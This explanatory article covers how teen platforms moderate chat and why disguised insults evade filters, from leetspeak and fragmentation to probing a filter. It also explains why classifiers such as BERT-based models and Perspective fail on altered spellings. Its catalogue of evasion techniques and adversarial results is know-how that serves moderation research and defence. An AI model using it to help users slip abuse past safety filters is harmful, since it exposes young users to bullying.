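# Moderating disguised offensive language on teenagers' social platforms

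## How does moderation work on the platforms teenagers use?

Content moderation means checking what people post or send on an online service against the service's rules and responding to violations. On the games, chat services and video apps that teenagers use, software does most of the first checking because messages are too numerous and arrive too fast for people to read them all. The software is meant to catch cyberbullying, among other things. Cyberbullying is repeated, deliberate harm done to a person through phones, games or online services. The criminologist Sameer Hinduja similarly defined it as "willful and repeated harm" in an interview with WestEd (2024), an education research agency, and stressed both adjectives. Because a single insult does not meet this definition, a filter that judges one message at a time is poorly suited to identifying cyberbullying.

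### One insult, from keyboard to appeal

Suppose an online game's rules forbid calling another player an idiot, and a fourteen-year-old types "ur an 1d10t" to a teammate. This is a simple case of obfuscation, which means changing how a message looks so that people still understand it but a filter may not detect it. Replacing letters with numbers or symbols that resemble them is called leetspeak.

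The message goes first to the operator's servers, which check it before the teammate sees it. The British Heart Foundation's messaging service is for its volunteers and isn't a teenage platform, but its help page describes this process more plainly than most. An AI engine scores text, emoji and media against the rules, and the message is then delivered or blocked.

Moderation often involves two checks. Agora's *Content moderation with Microsoft Azure*, a guide for developers who build chat into their apps, lists a profanity filter and a machine-learning model as separate tools. A profanity filter with "idiot" on its word list does not match "1d10t" unless someone has added that spelling. The machine-learning model is a text classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely a message is to break a rule. The operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks messages that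 score above it or takes other action. If, to use invented numbers, the classifier gives the plainly spelled insult 0.93 and the disguised one 0.61, a system with a threshold of 0.80 stops the first and delivers the second.

Platforms treat text above the threshold differently. Roblox (2025), a games platform with a very young audience, reports blocking forbidden text within milliseconds. For years it showed players hash marks in place of the blocked words. In March 2026 the company announced, in *Real-Time Rephrasing to Keep Gameplay Fluid*, that it would start replacing profanity with permitted wording because the hash marks made conversation hard to follow. In 2019, MPR News (2019) reported, Instagram began asking people who had typed a possibly offensive comment, "Are you sure you want to post this?", but still let them post it.

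One drawback of hash marks is that they immediately show senders that a disguised spelling has failed, so they can try another. According to the Roblox help page *Why am I getting warnings in chat?*, users who keep attempting messages that the filter catches get a "nudge" to stop, and then a mute that lengthens with each further violation.

Once the disguised insult in the example has reached the teammate, the system depends on people. The teammate can send a user report (also called a flag), which is a complaint about a message or account made through the platform's own tool. In Agora's design, the report goes to a console where moderators deal with both the message and its sender. A moderator can easily read "1d10t", but it is harder to tell whether two friends are teasing each other or whether this is the ninth such message this week. If the moderator upholds the report, the sender may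 get a warning, a time-out or a suspension. On Roblox, the notice includes the name of the policy and an option to appeal.

Software automatically scores messages, compares the scores with the threshold, blocks messages, and issues the first warnings and mutes. Reporting requires a person, and some users send false reports to get a target suspended. Operators differ in how they divide review, penalties and appeals between staff and software.

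### What the operator can see, and how soon it must act

Platforms have the least time to moderate chat in games. A call for help that arrives five seconds late is useless to a team, so a text filter has to finish almost instantly. Speech is harder still to moderate, because other players hear it as the speaker talks. Roblox says it cannot block voice the way it blocks text. Its voice classifier assesses speech within 15 seconds, in eight languages, and a warning then appears on screen. Other players have already heard the insult by then, so the warning can only discourage later ones.

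Game companies do control much of the setting, though. Roblox requires an age check before anyone can chat, and restricts chat to users of similar ages unless they are confirmed "Trusted Connections". Its filter also looks for invitations to continue the conversation elsewhere, where Roblox's checks no longer apply. Other designs give the recipient more control. According to Microsoft's developer documentation for Xbox, the recipient's setting determines whether moderated text appears, regardless of the sender's setting, and a game may let the recipient see the original. Unity's *Filter and censor messages with the adaptive chat filter* describes a filter that developers can adjust by type of content and severity, and that handles messages according to the user's language setting. Relying on that setting could make the filter less effective when teenagers mix two languages in a sentence.

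The operator of a chat service may hold months of conversation between the same people, where repetition would be visible. But with end-to-end encryption, as on WhatsApp and Signal, only the participants' devices can decode the messages, so any check has to run on those devices or wait until a recipient reports a message.

Video apps have more time to moderate comments. They can hold a comment for a few seconds or remove it an hour later without disrupting the discussion. But the meaning of a comment often depends on the video. "Nice one" is cruel under a clip of a classmate falling downstairs, and a classifier that receives only those two words can't detect the cruelty.

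Anonymous question apps let a user post a link and collect messages from people whose names the user never learns. The operator may still have an account or device record for each sender, but the recipient has none and cannot tell whether ten unpleasant messages come from ten people or from one. Messages usually arrive without any back-and-forth that would help a classifier interpret them. Because nobody is waiting for a live reply, an operator could hold doubtful messages for a slower check with little inconvenience to users.

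### Under-16 bans

Some governments have decided to ban younger teenagers from social media. Australia was the first country to do so, in December 2025. Meta says it removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to Australian under-16s in the first year, though one child may have had several accounts (*Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, The Straits Times, 2026). The national regulator's survey data show that the share of under-16s with a social media account fell only from 52.4% to 42.1% between December and March, and the share using a platform with or without an account from 85.9% to 81.5% (*Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, Xinhua, 2026). Most of those who had accounts before the ban still had them in March or had opened new ones. The regulator is investigating whether the big platforms comply. Smalley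 (2026), in *Under pressure from Australia*, counts dozens of countries, and the European Union, that have adopted bans for minors or are working towards them.

The United Kingdom's ban starts on 26 May 2027. The UK government expects it to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest (*Childhood first*, 2026). It expects the regulator, Ofcom, to publish the final list in May 2027. Messaging apps will stay open to children. Even a well-enforced ban would leave 16- and 17-year-olds on the listed platforms and younger teenagers in private chats. The Australian figures suggest that enforcement will be patchy at first.

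### How common is cyberbullying?

A widely repeated figure is that 32% of US middle and high school students experienced cyberbullying in the past 30 days. It comes from a 2025 survey by the Cyberbullying Research Center, which Hinduja directs with Justin Patchin. The announcement, *Cyberbullying Rates Continue to Climb* (2025), describes a sample of about 3,500 English- or Spanish-speaking 13- to 17-year-olds, chosen by quotas for age, race, gender and region to resemble the census. *Cyberbullying Rates Continue to Climb for U.S. Teenagers*, a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that more than 30% had been cyberbullied in the past 30 days and more than 58% at some point. Two companies' compilations give the 30-day figure second-hand, as 32.7% in Bright Defense's *Cyberbullying Statistics* and 33% in Swif's *Cyber Bullying Statistics for 2026*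 (2026). The 32% and 33% are evidently the same result, truncated in the first case and rounded in the second.

The Center's earlier national surveys gave lower 30-day figures. Patchin and Hinduja (2024), in *Cyberbullying Facts*, list 16.5% for 2016, 17.4% for 2019, 23.2% for 2021 and 26.5% for 2023. These figures suggest that the rate has about doubled in nine years. The same page also cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) survey of high school students that shows almost no change, with rates of 16.2% in 2011 and 16% in 2023. The CDC counts students who were bullied "through texting, Instagram, Facebook, or other social media" in the previous 12 months, according to the table templates for the *2025 and 2027 National Youth Risk Behavior Survey*. A 12-month period should capture more victims than a 30-day one, yet the CDC's 2023 rate was far lower than the Center's. The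 length of the period cannot explain that gap, so differences in the wording, the samples or both must. Patchin and Hinduja caution against comparing even their own studies directly. The rate may really have risen since 2023, but one series of surveys is weak evidence for it.

The wording of survey questions can considerably change the reported rate of cyberbullying. *Defining and measuring cyberbullying within the larger context of bullying victimization* compared different versions of the questions in two online surveys, each of 1,200 young people aged 6 to 17. Listing unpleasant experiences without a definition or the word "bully" produced higher rates, and probably counted some experiences that were not bullying. Very high headline figures may therefore partly reflect how the questions were asked. Thompson (2025), in *9 In 10 U.S. Teens Have Been Cyberbullied*, reported on a study of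 nearly 2,700 students that included subtle forms of cyberbullying, such as deliberate exclusion.

Surveys about particular acts are easier to interpret because their findings are narrower. *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. Roughly three in ten Snapchat users said that someone there had called them an offensive name, spread a rumour about them or physically threatened them. On Instagram and TikTok, about one in five did. Pew asked whether this had ever happened, so a single incident counted. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner surveyed 3,454 children aged 10 to 17 between December 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 11% said that someone online had threatened to hurt or kill them or had told others to do it, and 5% said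 this had happened in the past 12 months.

Text filters can catch only some of this harm, because leaving someone out of a group chat produces no message for a classifier to score. According to Swif's account of the 2025 American survey, such exclusion was the most common form (32.5%), just ahead of mean or hurtful comments (31.6%).

### Counting a filter's mistakes

None of these surveys counts the messages a filter has to sort. In a hypothetical example, users send 10,000 messages, of which 200 are abusive. The filter flags 400 messages, of which 160 are abusive.

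Precision is the share of flagged messages that really break the rule, here 160 out of 400, or 40%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the system flags, 160 out of 200, or 80%. The other 240 flagged messages are false positives, acceptable messages that the system flags, and if flagging means blocking, 240 harmless remarks never arrive. The 40 abusive messages that get through are false negatives. Researchers often merge precision and recall into one number, F1:

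F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / 1.20 ≈ 0.53

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, makes this filter look much better. Its accuracy is 97.2%, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 98%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row below is the case just described, and the other rows show how the same classifier might perform with a lower or higher threshold.

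| Threshold | Flagged | Abusive and flagged | Acceptable but flagged | Abusive but missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,000 | 190 | 810 | 10 | 19% | 95% | 0.32 |
| Middle | 400 | 160 | 240 | 40 | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |
| Higher | 150 | 120 | 30 | 80 | 80% | 60% | 0.69 |

The higher threshold has the best F1 but lets through twice as many abusive messages as the middle one. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the messages contain, because F1 counts a missed death threat the same as a missed "idiot", and operators should not. An operator can also set two thresholds, blocking messages that score above the upper one and asking the sender "are you sure?" about those that score between the two. False positives in that middle range are then much less disruptive.

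Precision also depends on the share of messages that are abusive, so a precision figure means little unless that share is known. The middle filter catches 80% of abusive messages and wrongly flags about 2.4% of acceptable ones. In a friendlier chat with only 20 abusive messages in 10,000, it would flag 16 of them along with about 244 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to about 6%. On a test set that is half abuse, the same filter would have a precision of 97%.

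Recall, the share of offensive messages that the filter catches, is hard to measure on a live service because nobody knows how many offensive messages there are. Operators know what the filter flagged and what users reported, but to estimate the rest, someone has to read a sample of the messages that went through. If those readers do not recognise a piece of slang as an insult, they will undercount the messages the filter missed and overestimate its recall.

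"1d10t" scored 0.61, below the threshold of 0.80, so it was a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would catch it, but would also flag every harmless message that scores between 0.60 and 0.80.

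## How do young users disguise abusive messages?

A sender can hide an insult from a filter by changing its letters (such as "1d10t" for "idiot"), using a different word, splitting it across messages, or sending it in another medium. Each kind of disguise requires the intended readers to know something different. This limits how heavily a sender can disguise an insult, because someone must still be able to decode it for it to hurt.

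Many of these disguises are also called algospeak, meaning substitute words or spellings that people use because they believe an algorithm penalizes the usual ones. Most research on algospeak is about people who are not abusing anyone, but it is still useful here because bullies use much the same tricks as video-makers who fear being penalized.

### Letters, words, messages and media

Besides swapping letters for numbers, a sender can drop a vowel, repeat a letter, put a full stop in the middle of a word or spell it by sound, as in "eediot". Readers need to know little more than the ordinary word to recognise the disguised one, and saying the disguised one aloud often helps. *@lgosp3@k*, the linguist erynn young's catalogue of disguises on TikTok, also lists foreign words that sound like English swear words but are inoffensive in their own language.

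A sender can replace the whole offensive word with an abbreviation, a euphemism, a metaphor or a private code word, which may leave no trace of the original spelling. Readers must then know the replacement or work it out from the context. Suppose a boy once cried at school on a Tuesday, and his classmates have called him "Tuesday" ever since. If one of them sends him "Happy Tuesday" on a Friday, a moderator outside the class would not recognise the insult. Youth slang in its normal spelling poses the same problem, but less severely, because more people know it.

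Users can also split an insult across several messages, such as "ur an", "id" and "iot". A filter that scores each message separately never checks the whole insult. To understand it, readers need to see the messages in order and notice that they come from one person, which is easy in a private chat but harder in a busy game, where other players' messages come in between.

Some senders avoid typed words by using an emoji, putting the insult in a picture or mouthing it in a video. To understand the insult, viewers have to see the image or gesture, and with emoji they also have to know the current meaning, which may have changed since last year. Senders can easily combine all these disguises, for example by abbreviating half of an insult, misspelling the rest and posting the two halves separately.

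Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure the trade-off between keeping a message understandable to readers and helping it escape detection. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered each in seven ways, including misspellings, emoji and code words, at five strengths, which produced 700 items. They then asked seven large language models (programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions) to recover the original words and decide whether each statement was misinformation.

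The most detailed results are for one model, GPT-4o-mini. A single unfamiliar code word cut its rate of correct reconstruction to 40%, whereas it recovered most misspelt words at every strength of misspelling. Even at the highest strength, the model still flagged more than 80% of the statements with unfamiliar misspellings. When code words replaced an average of 2.7 words per statement, it failed to flag half of the statements.

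The code words were new to the models, whereas classmates may have been using theirs for weeks. Fillies and colleagues expect groups with more shared background to understand more heavily disguised messages. They did not test this on people, and they used false claims about masks rather than insults, so the results may not apply to teenagers' chats. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model by now. Still, it is plausible that code words hide an insult better than misspellings do, and also leave fewer readers able to understand it. Agarwal and Falade (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, found that recognizing coded hostility about climate change on Reddit also depends on the reader's background. Any reader alert to euphemism can spot some of it, but only experts can spot the kind that misuses scientific jargon.

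Researchers have rarely counted disguises in real posts. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, using posts by fans of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. The posts came from Reddit and the Chinese social media platform Weibo. A language model identified 4,013 different offensive expressions in Chinese and 606 in English, and the researchers sorted them by type of disguise.

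| Type of disguise | Share of offensive expressions on Weibo | Share on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.5% | 16.2% |
| Abbreviations | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Substituted characters or altered spelling | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Emoji | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Any of these | 39.9% | 22.8% |

These figures are shares of different expressions, not of posts, so an insult that a thousand people typed counts once. They are too low because they leave out posts that the language model missed because of their disguise. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues count words such as "salty" (petty or upset) as slang, and people who call someone salty are usually not hiding anything.

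The 0.3% for altered spelling on Reddit (two of 606 expressions) is almost worthless as a measure of leetspeak, because the researchers' program kept only runs of two or more letters from English posts. It would have discarded "1d10t" before the count. The large share of slang is harder to dismiss, although the users were fans of one kind of game and not a sample of teenagers.

### The Roblox audit

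The best evidence from a platform with many young users comes from Roblox. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded public chat in the 9+ and 13+ settings of four popular games (Adopt Me!, Berry Avenue RP, Brookhaven RP and Royale High) in 2024 and 2025. Roblox gives researchers no way to download chat, so Kaushik and Hasan filmed the chat window and used software to read the text from the video. In two hours of chat that they also typed out by hand, the software recovered 92% of the messages, nearly letter for letter.

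The paper reports 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, but the message counts for the four games in its table add up to only 1,941,005. The difference, 99,834, is about the size of a hand-labelled sample, which the larger total may include twice. Both totals are about two million.

The researchers filmed the chat after Roblox's filter had acted on it, so they saw what the other players saw, with hash marks in place of anything the filter had blocked. Between 4% and 5% of messages contained hash marks.

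To find harmful chat that the filter had missed, Kaushik and Hasan cut the text into 50-line blocks, which they call conversations. Two annotators labelled 2,000 of these and judged 287 of the 1,967 English ones unsafe. The researchers used this sample to compare four language models and chose gpt-oss-120b, which they ran on their own machines so that no messages went to an outside company. The model gave each conversation one of four labels, from "Absolutely SAFE" to "Absolutely UNSAFE". The researchers then read conversations with the most severe label, category by category, until they stopped finding new patterns. Of the 440 they read, 322 (73%) really were unsafe.

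The model was only a rough filter. On the hand-labelled sample, its recall was 71% and its precision was 31% according to the paper's text or 32% according to a table, though only the table's figure fits the reported F1 of 44%. These scores count every label except "Absolutely SAFE" as a flag, but the researchers read only conversations with the most severe label. This helps explain why so many of the conversations they read were truly unsafe. It also means that they missed at least 29% of the unsafe conversations, and probably more.

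They also defined "unsafe" broadly. The instructions to the model put both mild swearing, such as "damn", and talk about being gay or lesbian under the most severe label.

The model gave 5,208 conversations the most severe label. Elsewhere, the paper reports a total of 7,254 unsafe conversations. The rows in its table of harms add up to 6,780, but one conversation can fall under several harms, so the table is more useful for comparing categories than for counting conversations. Profanity is the most common harm with 1,425, followed by bullying and harassment with 1,350 and grooming (building a child's trust in order to abuse them) with 1,255. The researchers confirmed 51 of the 60 bullying conversations they read. Some of the chat that got through needed no disguise, because each line was mild and only the whole exchange was cruel.

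To study evasion, Kaushik and Hasan selected users who had at least seven messages filtered by Roblox, covering all four games and a range of filtering rates. They read each user's full chat history and stopped after 94 users and 12,612 messages, when further users revealed no new techniques. They describe six evasion techniques.

The technique the researchers saw most often was fragmentation. After the filter blocked a message, the sender spread it over several lines or repeated only the missing part, and the surrounding lines made the meaning clear. Two other techniques, altered spelling and leetspeak, change the letters. Altered spelling includes spelling by sound and adding stray punctuation. Code words were mostly abbreviations, and all the ones they saw stood for swear words or insults. In what the researchers call lexical retry, the sender expressed the same thing in another form,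 for instance by reordering the sentence or writing out numbers as words.

In the sixth technique, probing, the sender tries one version of a message after another to learn what the filter blocks and find a disguise that works. One user complained about the filter while doing this. Hash marks make probing easier when they cover only part of a message, because they show which word was blocked. All the recordings predate Roblox's switch to rephrasing and its filter upgrade in March 2026, and users may behave differently now that the filter's response to blocked words has changed.

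Kaushik and Hasan chose the 94 users because the filter had caught them repeatedly, so their messages show which disguises occur on Roblox but not how common each one is among players. The categories also overlap, and one exchange in the paper illustrates both fragmentation and code words. The recordings do not reveal anyone's age, so although the games attract children, some of the 94 users may have been adults.

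The transcription also affects the findings. The software sometimes misread letters, such as "y" as "v", and these errors can look like deliberate misspellings. It also discarded lines that were more than 85% similar to another line. "Ur such an idiot lol" and "ur such an id1ot lol" differ in one character out of 20, so this step may have removed some of the retries the researchers were looking for, as well as repeated insults. The software also transcribed emoji poorly, so their absence from the six techniques doesn't show that players don't use them.

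### Motives other than abuse

Some of the evasion in the audit was not abusive. After the filter blocked a name, one user reworded the sentence to tell the other players the name. Getting round the filter like this may well be unwise, because Roblox filters personal details to protect children.

On TikTok, people often disguise words to avoid a penalty. The platform's guidelines prohibit broad types of content without listing the forbidden words, as young notes, so users have to guess. *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025), a researcher's summary of their own survey of TikTok users' motives, reports that people mostly use disguised words when they post the kind of content they believe TikTok moderates. Some groups, especially Black users, also treat the disguises as a chance to be creative with language.

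How often TikTok really penalises these words is unclear. Kendra Calhoun, a linguistic anthropologist, said in a 2024 interview with the University of Illinois that there are no public statistics on the platform's moderation practices. In her research, the users who most feared losing their audience were mainly from marginalised groups. Some were discussing racism or sexuality, subjects on which a crude filter could easily mistake a victim's account for abuse. young warns that people could use the same methods to hide threats and hate speech, but found no examples while compiling the catalogue.

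Users keep disguising words for play and to show group identity, even when they don't fear a penalty. Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that TikTok users had begun to disguise words in videos that ran little risk of removal, to be inventive, comment on society or show their political allegiance. In WILL's radio interview *from cool to selfie to slay linguists book explores evolution of language*, the linguist Adam Aleksic traces "unalive", meaning to kill or to die by suicide, from a Spider-Man meme of 2013 to a Roblox meme of 2018. TikTok users who wanted to talk about mental health adopted the word later because they thought the platform would suppress the ordinary terms. A teenager who types it today may be avoiding a filter, repeating a joke or just talking the way friends talk.

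Disguising words can become a widespread habit even among people who have no wish to insult anyone. For *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) collected 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell film plots in Chinese. At least 73 of the channels also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Their creators often say the ordinary word aloud and alter it only in the caption embedded in the video image. Zhao extracted the captions with software, had the language model GPT-4o suggest which words were altered, and checked the suggestions by hand, producing a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The dictionary includes only terms in which Latin letters replace Chinese characters. It leaves out emoji, nicknames and omitted words, so it understates how common the practice is.

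About 80% of the channels altered words at least sometimes, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Words about killing were altered at the highest rate, but still only 5.5% of the time. Creators evidently did not agree on what was dangerous. They also altered superlatives such as "first" and "most" more than 10,000 times in total. Chinese law forbids such absolute claims in advertising, and some creators seem to have applied the ban to film plots.

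Zhao had no access to Douyin's moderation records, so looked for the creators' reasons by running 5% of the captions through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words. At least one tool flagged 61 (36%) of the 171 altered words in this sample. The tools also raised about 4,000 flags on words the creators had not altered. The creators' sense of what was risky therefore matched poorly even with the results of these tools.

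A vice-president of Douyin has said that the word restrictions apply only to e-commerce, and that many supposed lists of sensitive words are rumours. Zhao says users keep altering words because they do not trust such assurances. That is plausible, but an executive has reasons to play down moderation, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the feared penalties are real without the company's records.

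Creators altered words less often overall, by 1.3 percentage points, in videos that contained a paid advertisement. Zhao had expected them to alter more, because they have more to lose in these videos, and has no firm explanation for the drop. The creators did alter superlatives more often (3.0% of the time, against 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same days), perhaps because the rules on superlatives are explicit. Only 498 videos contained such advertisements.

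These were adults narrating films, and teenagers in a group chat may have different habits. But the captions show that an altered spelling is weak evidence of bad intent. A filter that treated every disguised word as abuse would also block people describing a murder in a film.

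## Why does a changed spelling defeat a text classifier?

A computer stores "idiot" and "id1ot" as different strings of characters, and nothing in them marks "1" as a stand-in for "i". Whether a filter still detects the insult depends on how it converts characters into the units it calculates with. Word lists, word-count classifiers, models that split words into pieces, and large language models do this differently, and they lose the evidence of abuse at different stages of processing.

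### Word lists and word counts

A word list detects only exact matches, so "id1ot" gives it no evidence of an insult. The operator can add that spelling, but there are many others. If each of the five letters had three readable substitutes, the word would have 4^5 = 1,024 spellings, not counting those with repeated letters or inserted full stops. Matching every word that is one edit away from "idiot" (one character changed, added or removed) would catch some of these, but it would also block "idiom".

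A word-count classifier learns a weight for each word in its training examples. To score a message, it adds the weights of the words to a fixed starting value and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose the starting value is −2 and the weights are 0.3 for "ur", 0 for "an" and 4 for "idiot" (all invented numbers):

"ur an idiot": z = −2 + 0.3 + 0 + 4 = 2.3, score ≈ 0.91

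"ur an id1ot": z = −2 + 0.3 + 0 = −1.7, score ≈ 0.15

If "id1ot" never appeared in training, it has no weight, so the program leaves it out of the sum. The disguised insult then gets the same score as the harmless fragment "ur an". Bodapati, Gella and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* that word-based models can treat two spellings of a word as two different words.

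Misspellings affect a classifier much less when it sorts text by topic. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which word-count classifiers lost less accuracy than expected even with up to 40% of the words misspelled. A news story about football contains dozens of football words, so many will still be spelled correctly. But an insult may depend on a single word, which the sender alters.

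Some classifiers reduce the problem by breaking each word into short, overlapping sequences of letters, so that similar spellings share some sequences. How many they share depends on where the change falls. Both altered spellings below are one edit away from "idiot".

| Spelling | Three-letter sequences | Shared with "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| idiot | idi, dio, iot | |
| idioot | idi, dio, ioo, oot | 2 of 5 different sequences |
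| id1ot | id1, d1o, 1ot | 0 of 6 different sequences |

Every three-letter sequence in a five-letter word includes the middle letter, so changing "idiot" to "id1ot" changes all three. Adding an "o" to make "idioot" leaves two of them, "idi" and "dio", intact. A classifier that used two-letter sequences would still find "id" and "ot" in "id1ot", but these also occur in "kid" and "hot", so they are poor evidence of an insult.

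Bodapati and colleagues added letter sequences to a word-based neural network and tested it on Wikipedia discussion comments labelled for personal attacks. F1 rose only from 0.928 to 0.932. The comments may have contained too few disguised words to show a larger benefit. The researchers also weighted F1 by the number of abusive and harmless comments, and only about one comment in seven was abusive, so the score mostly reflected performance on harmless comments.

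### Models that read word pieces

Many moderation classifiers since 2019 have been based on BERT, a Google language model that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text using a fixed vocabulary of common words and pieces. If a word isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer takes the longest piece that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with the rest.

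*Noisy Text Data* (2020) reports that BERT's tokenizer splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e". The tokenizer can also split correctly spelled insults if they are rare. In *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, Emmery and colleagues (2022) show that it keeps "stupid" whole but splits "dweeb" into "d", "we" and "eb". A tokenizer might likewise split "id1ot" into "id", "1" and "ot", though this example is hypothetical.

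The model then looks up the list of numbers it has learned for each token. If "idiot" is a single token, its numbers reflect the many sentences in which people used it as an insult, whereas the numbers for "id", "1" and "ot" reflect mostly harmless text. The word-count classifier discards the disguised word, but this model keeps the pieces, and its later stages have to recover the insult from their combination and the surrounding words.

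Researchers have disagreed about whether word pieces help. *HABERTOR* (2020), a paper on a hate speech detector, reports that they handle deliberately misspelled abuse better without requiring a huge vocabulary. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, counted fixed vocabularies as a weakness against misspellings. Both can be right, because splitting a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces gives the model more information than treating it as unknown, but less than the correct spelling would. The survey of misspellings reports that BERT is highly sensitive to typing errors even when they are infrequent. Replacing the tokenizer does not easily fix this. *Noisy Text Data* reports that BERT's performance fell further when it was given whole words or letter sequences instead, which is unsurprising because the model had learned from word pieces.

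### Large language models

A large language model usually processes text as tokens too, so it receives "id1ot" in pieces. But it was trained on far more text than BERT, and its early layers (the first stages of its calculation) can often put a broken word back together.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested how split and misspelled words affect the internal representations of Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023. They took words that the model normally reads as one token and split them at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the model's representation of the last piece was closest to that of the original word. At the best layer, this was true of more than 80% of the words. When they instead added a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting letters, the figure was only about 40%. If a match at any layer counts, the figures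 are 93% for split words and 66% for words with typos. Typos therefore did much more harm than splits. The typos did not include digits that resemble letters, and newer models may well do better.

Where a word is split into tokens can greatly affect a model's predictions, even when the spelling is correct. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split "advanced" in two ways. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama2-7B predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did after the whole word. After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word.

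Busigin and Pinter found that all twelve models they examined rebuild a split word in two steps. First, a mechanism called attention passes information from the earlier pieces to the last one. A second part of the layer then combines this information with the last piece to form something close to the whole word. If this fails, the later layers may have no access to the word's meaning. An altered spelling can cause trouble both by supplying the wrong letters and by making the word split in an awkward place.

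A large language model can often read through a simple disguise such as "id1ot", partly because a preceding phrase like "ur an" suggests an insult. In the COVID-19 experiment by Fillies and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini recovered most of the misspelt words. But the model still has to decide whether the message breaks the rules, and it can get that wrong even after reading every word correctly.

### What the training examples leave out

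A classifier can learn that "id1ot" is an insult if that spelling appears often enough in its training data, but it usually appears too rarely. *ContiGuard* (2026), a paper about detecting toxic text as disguises change, notes that most toxicity datasets ignore altered text and that the few exceptions cover a narrow range of alterations. Collecting more messages helps only slowly, because a dataset with a thousand examples of "idiot" may contain each altered spelling once or not at all.

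A test set drawn from the same source as the training data lacks the same altered spellings, so a classifier can score well on it and then fail on a live service. The Polish safety benchmark *PL-Guard* (2025) includes a second copy of its 900 test items with typing errors, swapped characters and similar changes to address this.

The way researchers find abusive examples can widen the gap. Abuse makes up a small share of most text, so searching for offensive words finds examples with much less labelling than sampling messages at random. According to Bodapati and colleagues, the compilers of one widely used Twitter dataset of 16,907 labelled tweets searched for common racist and sexist slurs over two months. That search would have missed a tweet whose only slur was disguised. A classifier trained on the results learns to associate abuse with common slurs in their usual spelling, and tests on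 other tweets from the same search will seem to confirm that pattern.

A single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in the same dataset and 90% of the racist ones, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). Bodapati and colleagues could download only 17 of the 1,970 tweets labelled as racist for their own study, perhaps because one account had disappeared. A classifier trained on so few authors may learn one person's vocabulary and spelling habits instead of general signs of abuse.

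Datasets about cyberbullying often contain few examples of it. Of the six that Emmery and colleagues used, five have between 237 and 1,025 examples. The largest comes from Ask.fm, a question-and-answer site that allowed anonymous posts and had many young users. They counted 5,001 of its messages as bullying and 89,404 as not bullying. The dataset dates from 2015, so its slang is more than a decade old. Its bullying category also includes messages from victims defending themselves and from people helping them, so a classifier trained on these labels will learn to flag messages from some of the people it should protect.

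Much of the other training text comes from places where adults probably do most of the writing, such as Wikipedia discussion pages and news comment sections. Ordinary teenage spelling, such as "ur" or a word without vowels, is likely to be less common there, so a classifier trained on that text may struggle with teenagers' messages even when nobody is trying to hide anything. The people labeling examples may also mistake friendly teasing for abuse, or miss an insult they have never heard. None of these studies compares the same classifier on adults' and teenagers' messages, so they do not show how large the effect is.

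### Perspective and the early tests

The best-known classifier trained on such comments is Perspective, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. This free service scores a text from 0 to 1 for how "toxic" it is, which roughly means how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion by being rude or disrespectful. In February of that year, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested nine sample phrases that scored between 79% and 91%, and found that small spelling changes lowered the scores to between 2% and 20% (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017).

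Perspective became a standard tool anyway. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that the tool handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. They also found 241 research papers that used or studied it.

Jigsaw later tried to reduce this weakness by doing without a fixed vocabulary. Lees and colleagues at Jigsaw and Google described a model that reads bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters. In bytes, "idiot" is 105, 100, 105, 111, 116, and "id1ot" is 105, 100, 49, 111, 116. Four of the five numbers match in value and position, so the model's input preserves more of the word's form than it would with a fixed vocabulary. The model still has to learn from examples that 49 can stand in for 105.

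Lees and colleagues tested the effect of changed spelling by replacing between 0% and 50% of the letters in English comments with readable substitutes. All the models they compared got worse as the share rose, including the version of Perspective then in use. The byte-based model did best at every level of alteration, though it had no clear advantage on clean text. The substitutions were random, so many fell on harmless words, whereas a bully would be more likely to concentrate on the insult.

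In December 2021, Jigsaw introduced a larger version of the byte-based model for ten new languages. English was still on the older system, but Jigsaw planned to move the remaining languages to the new model.

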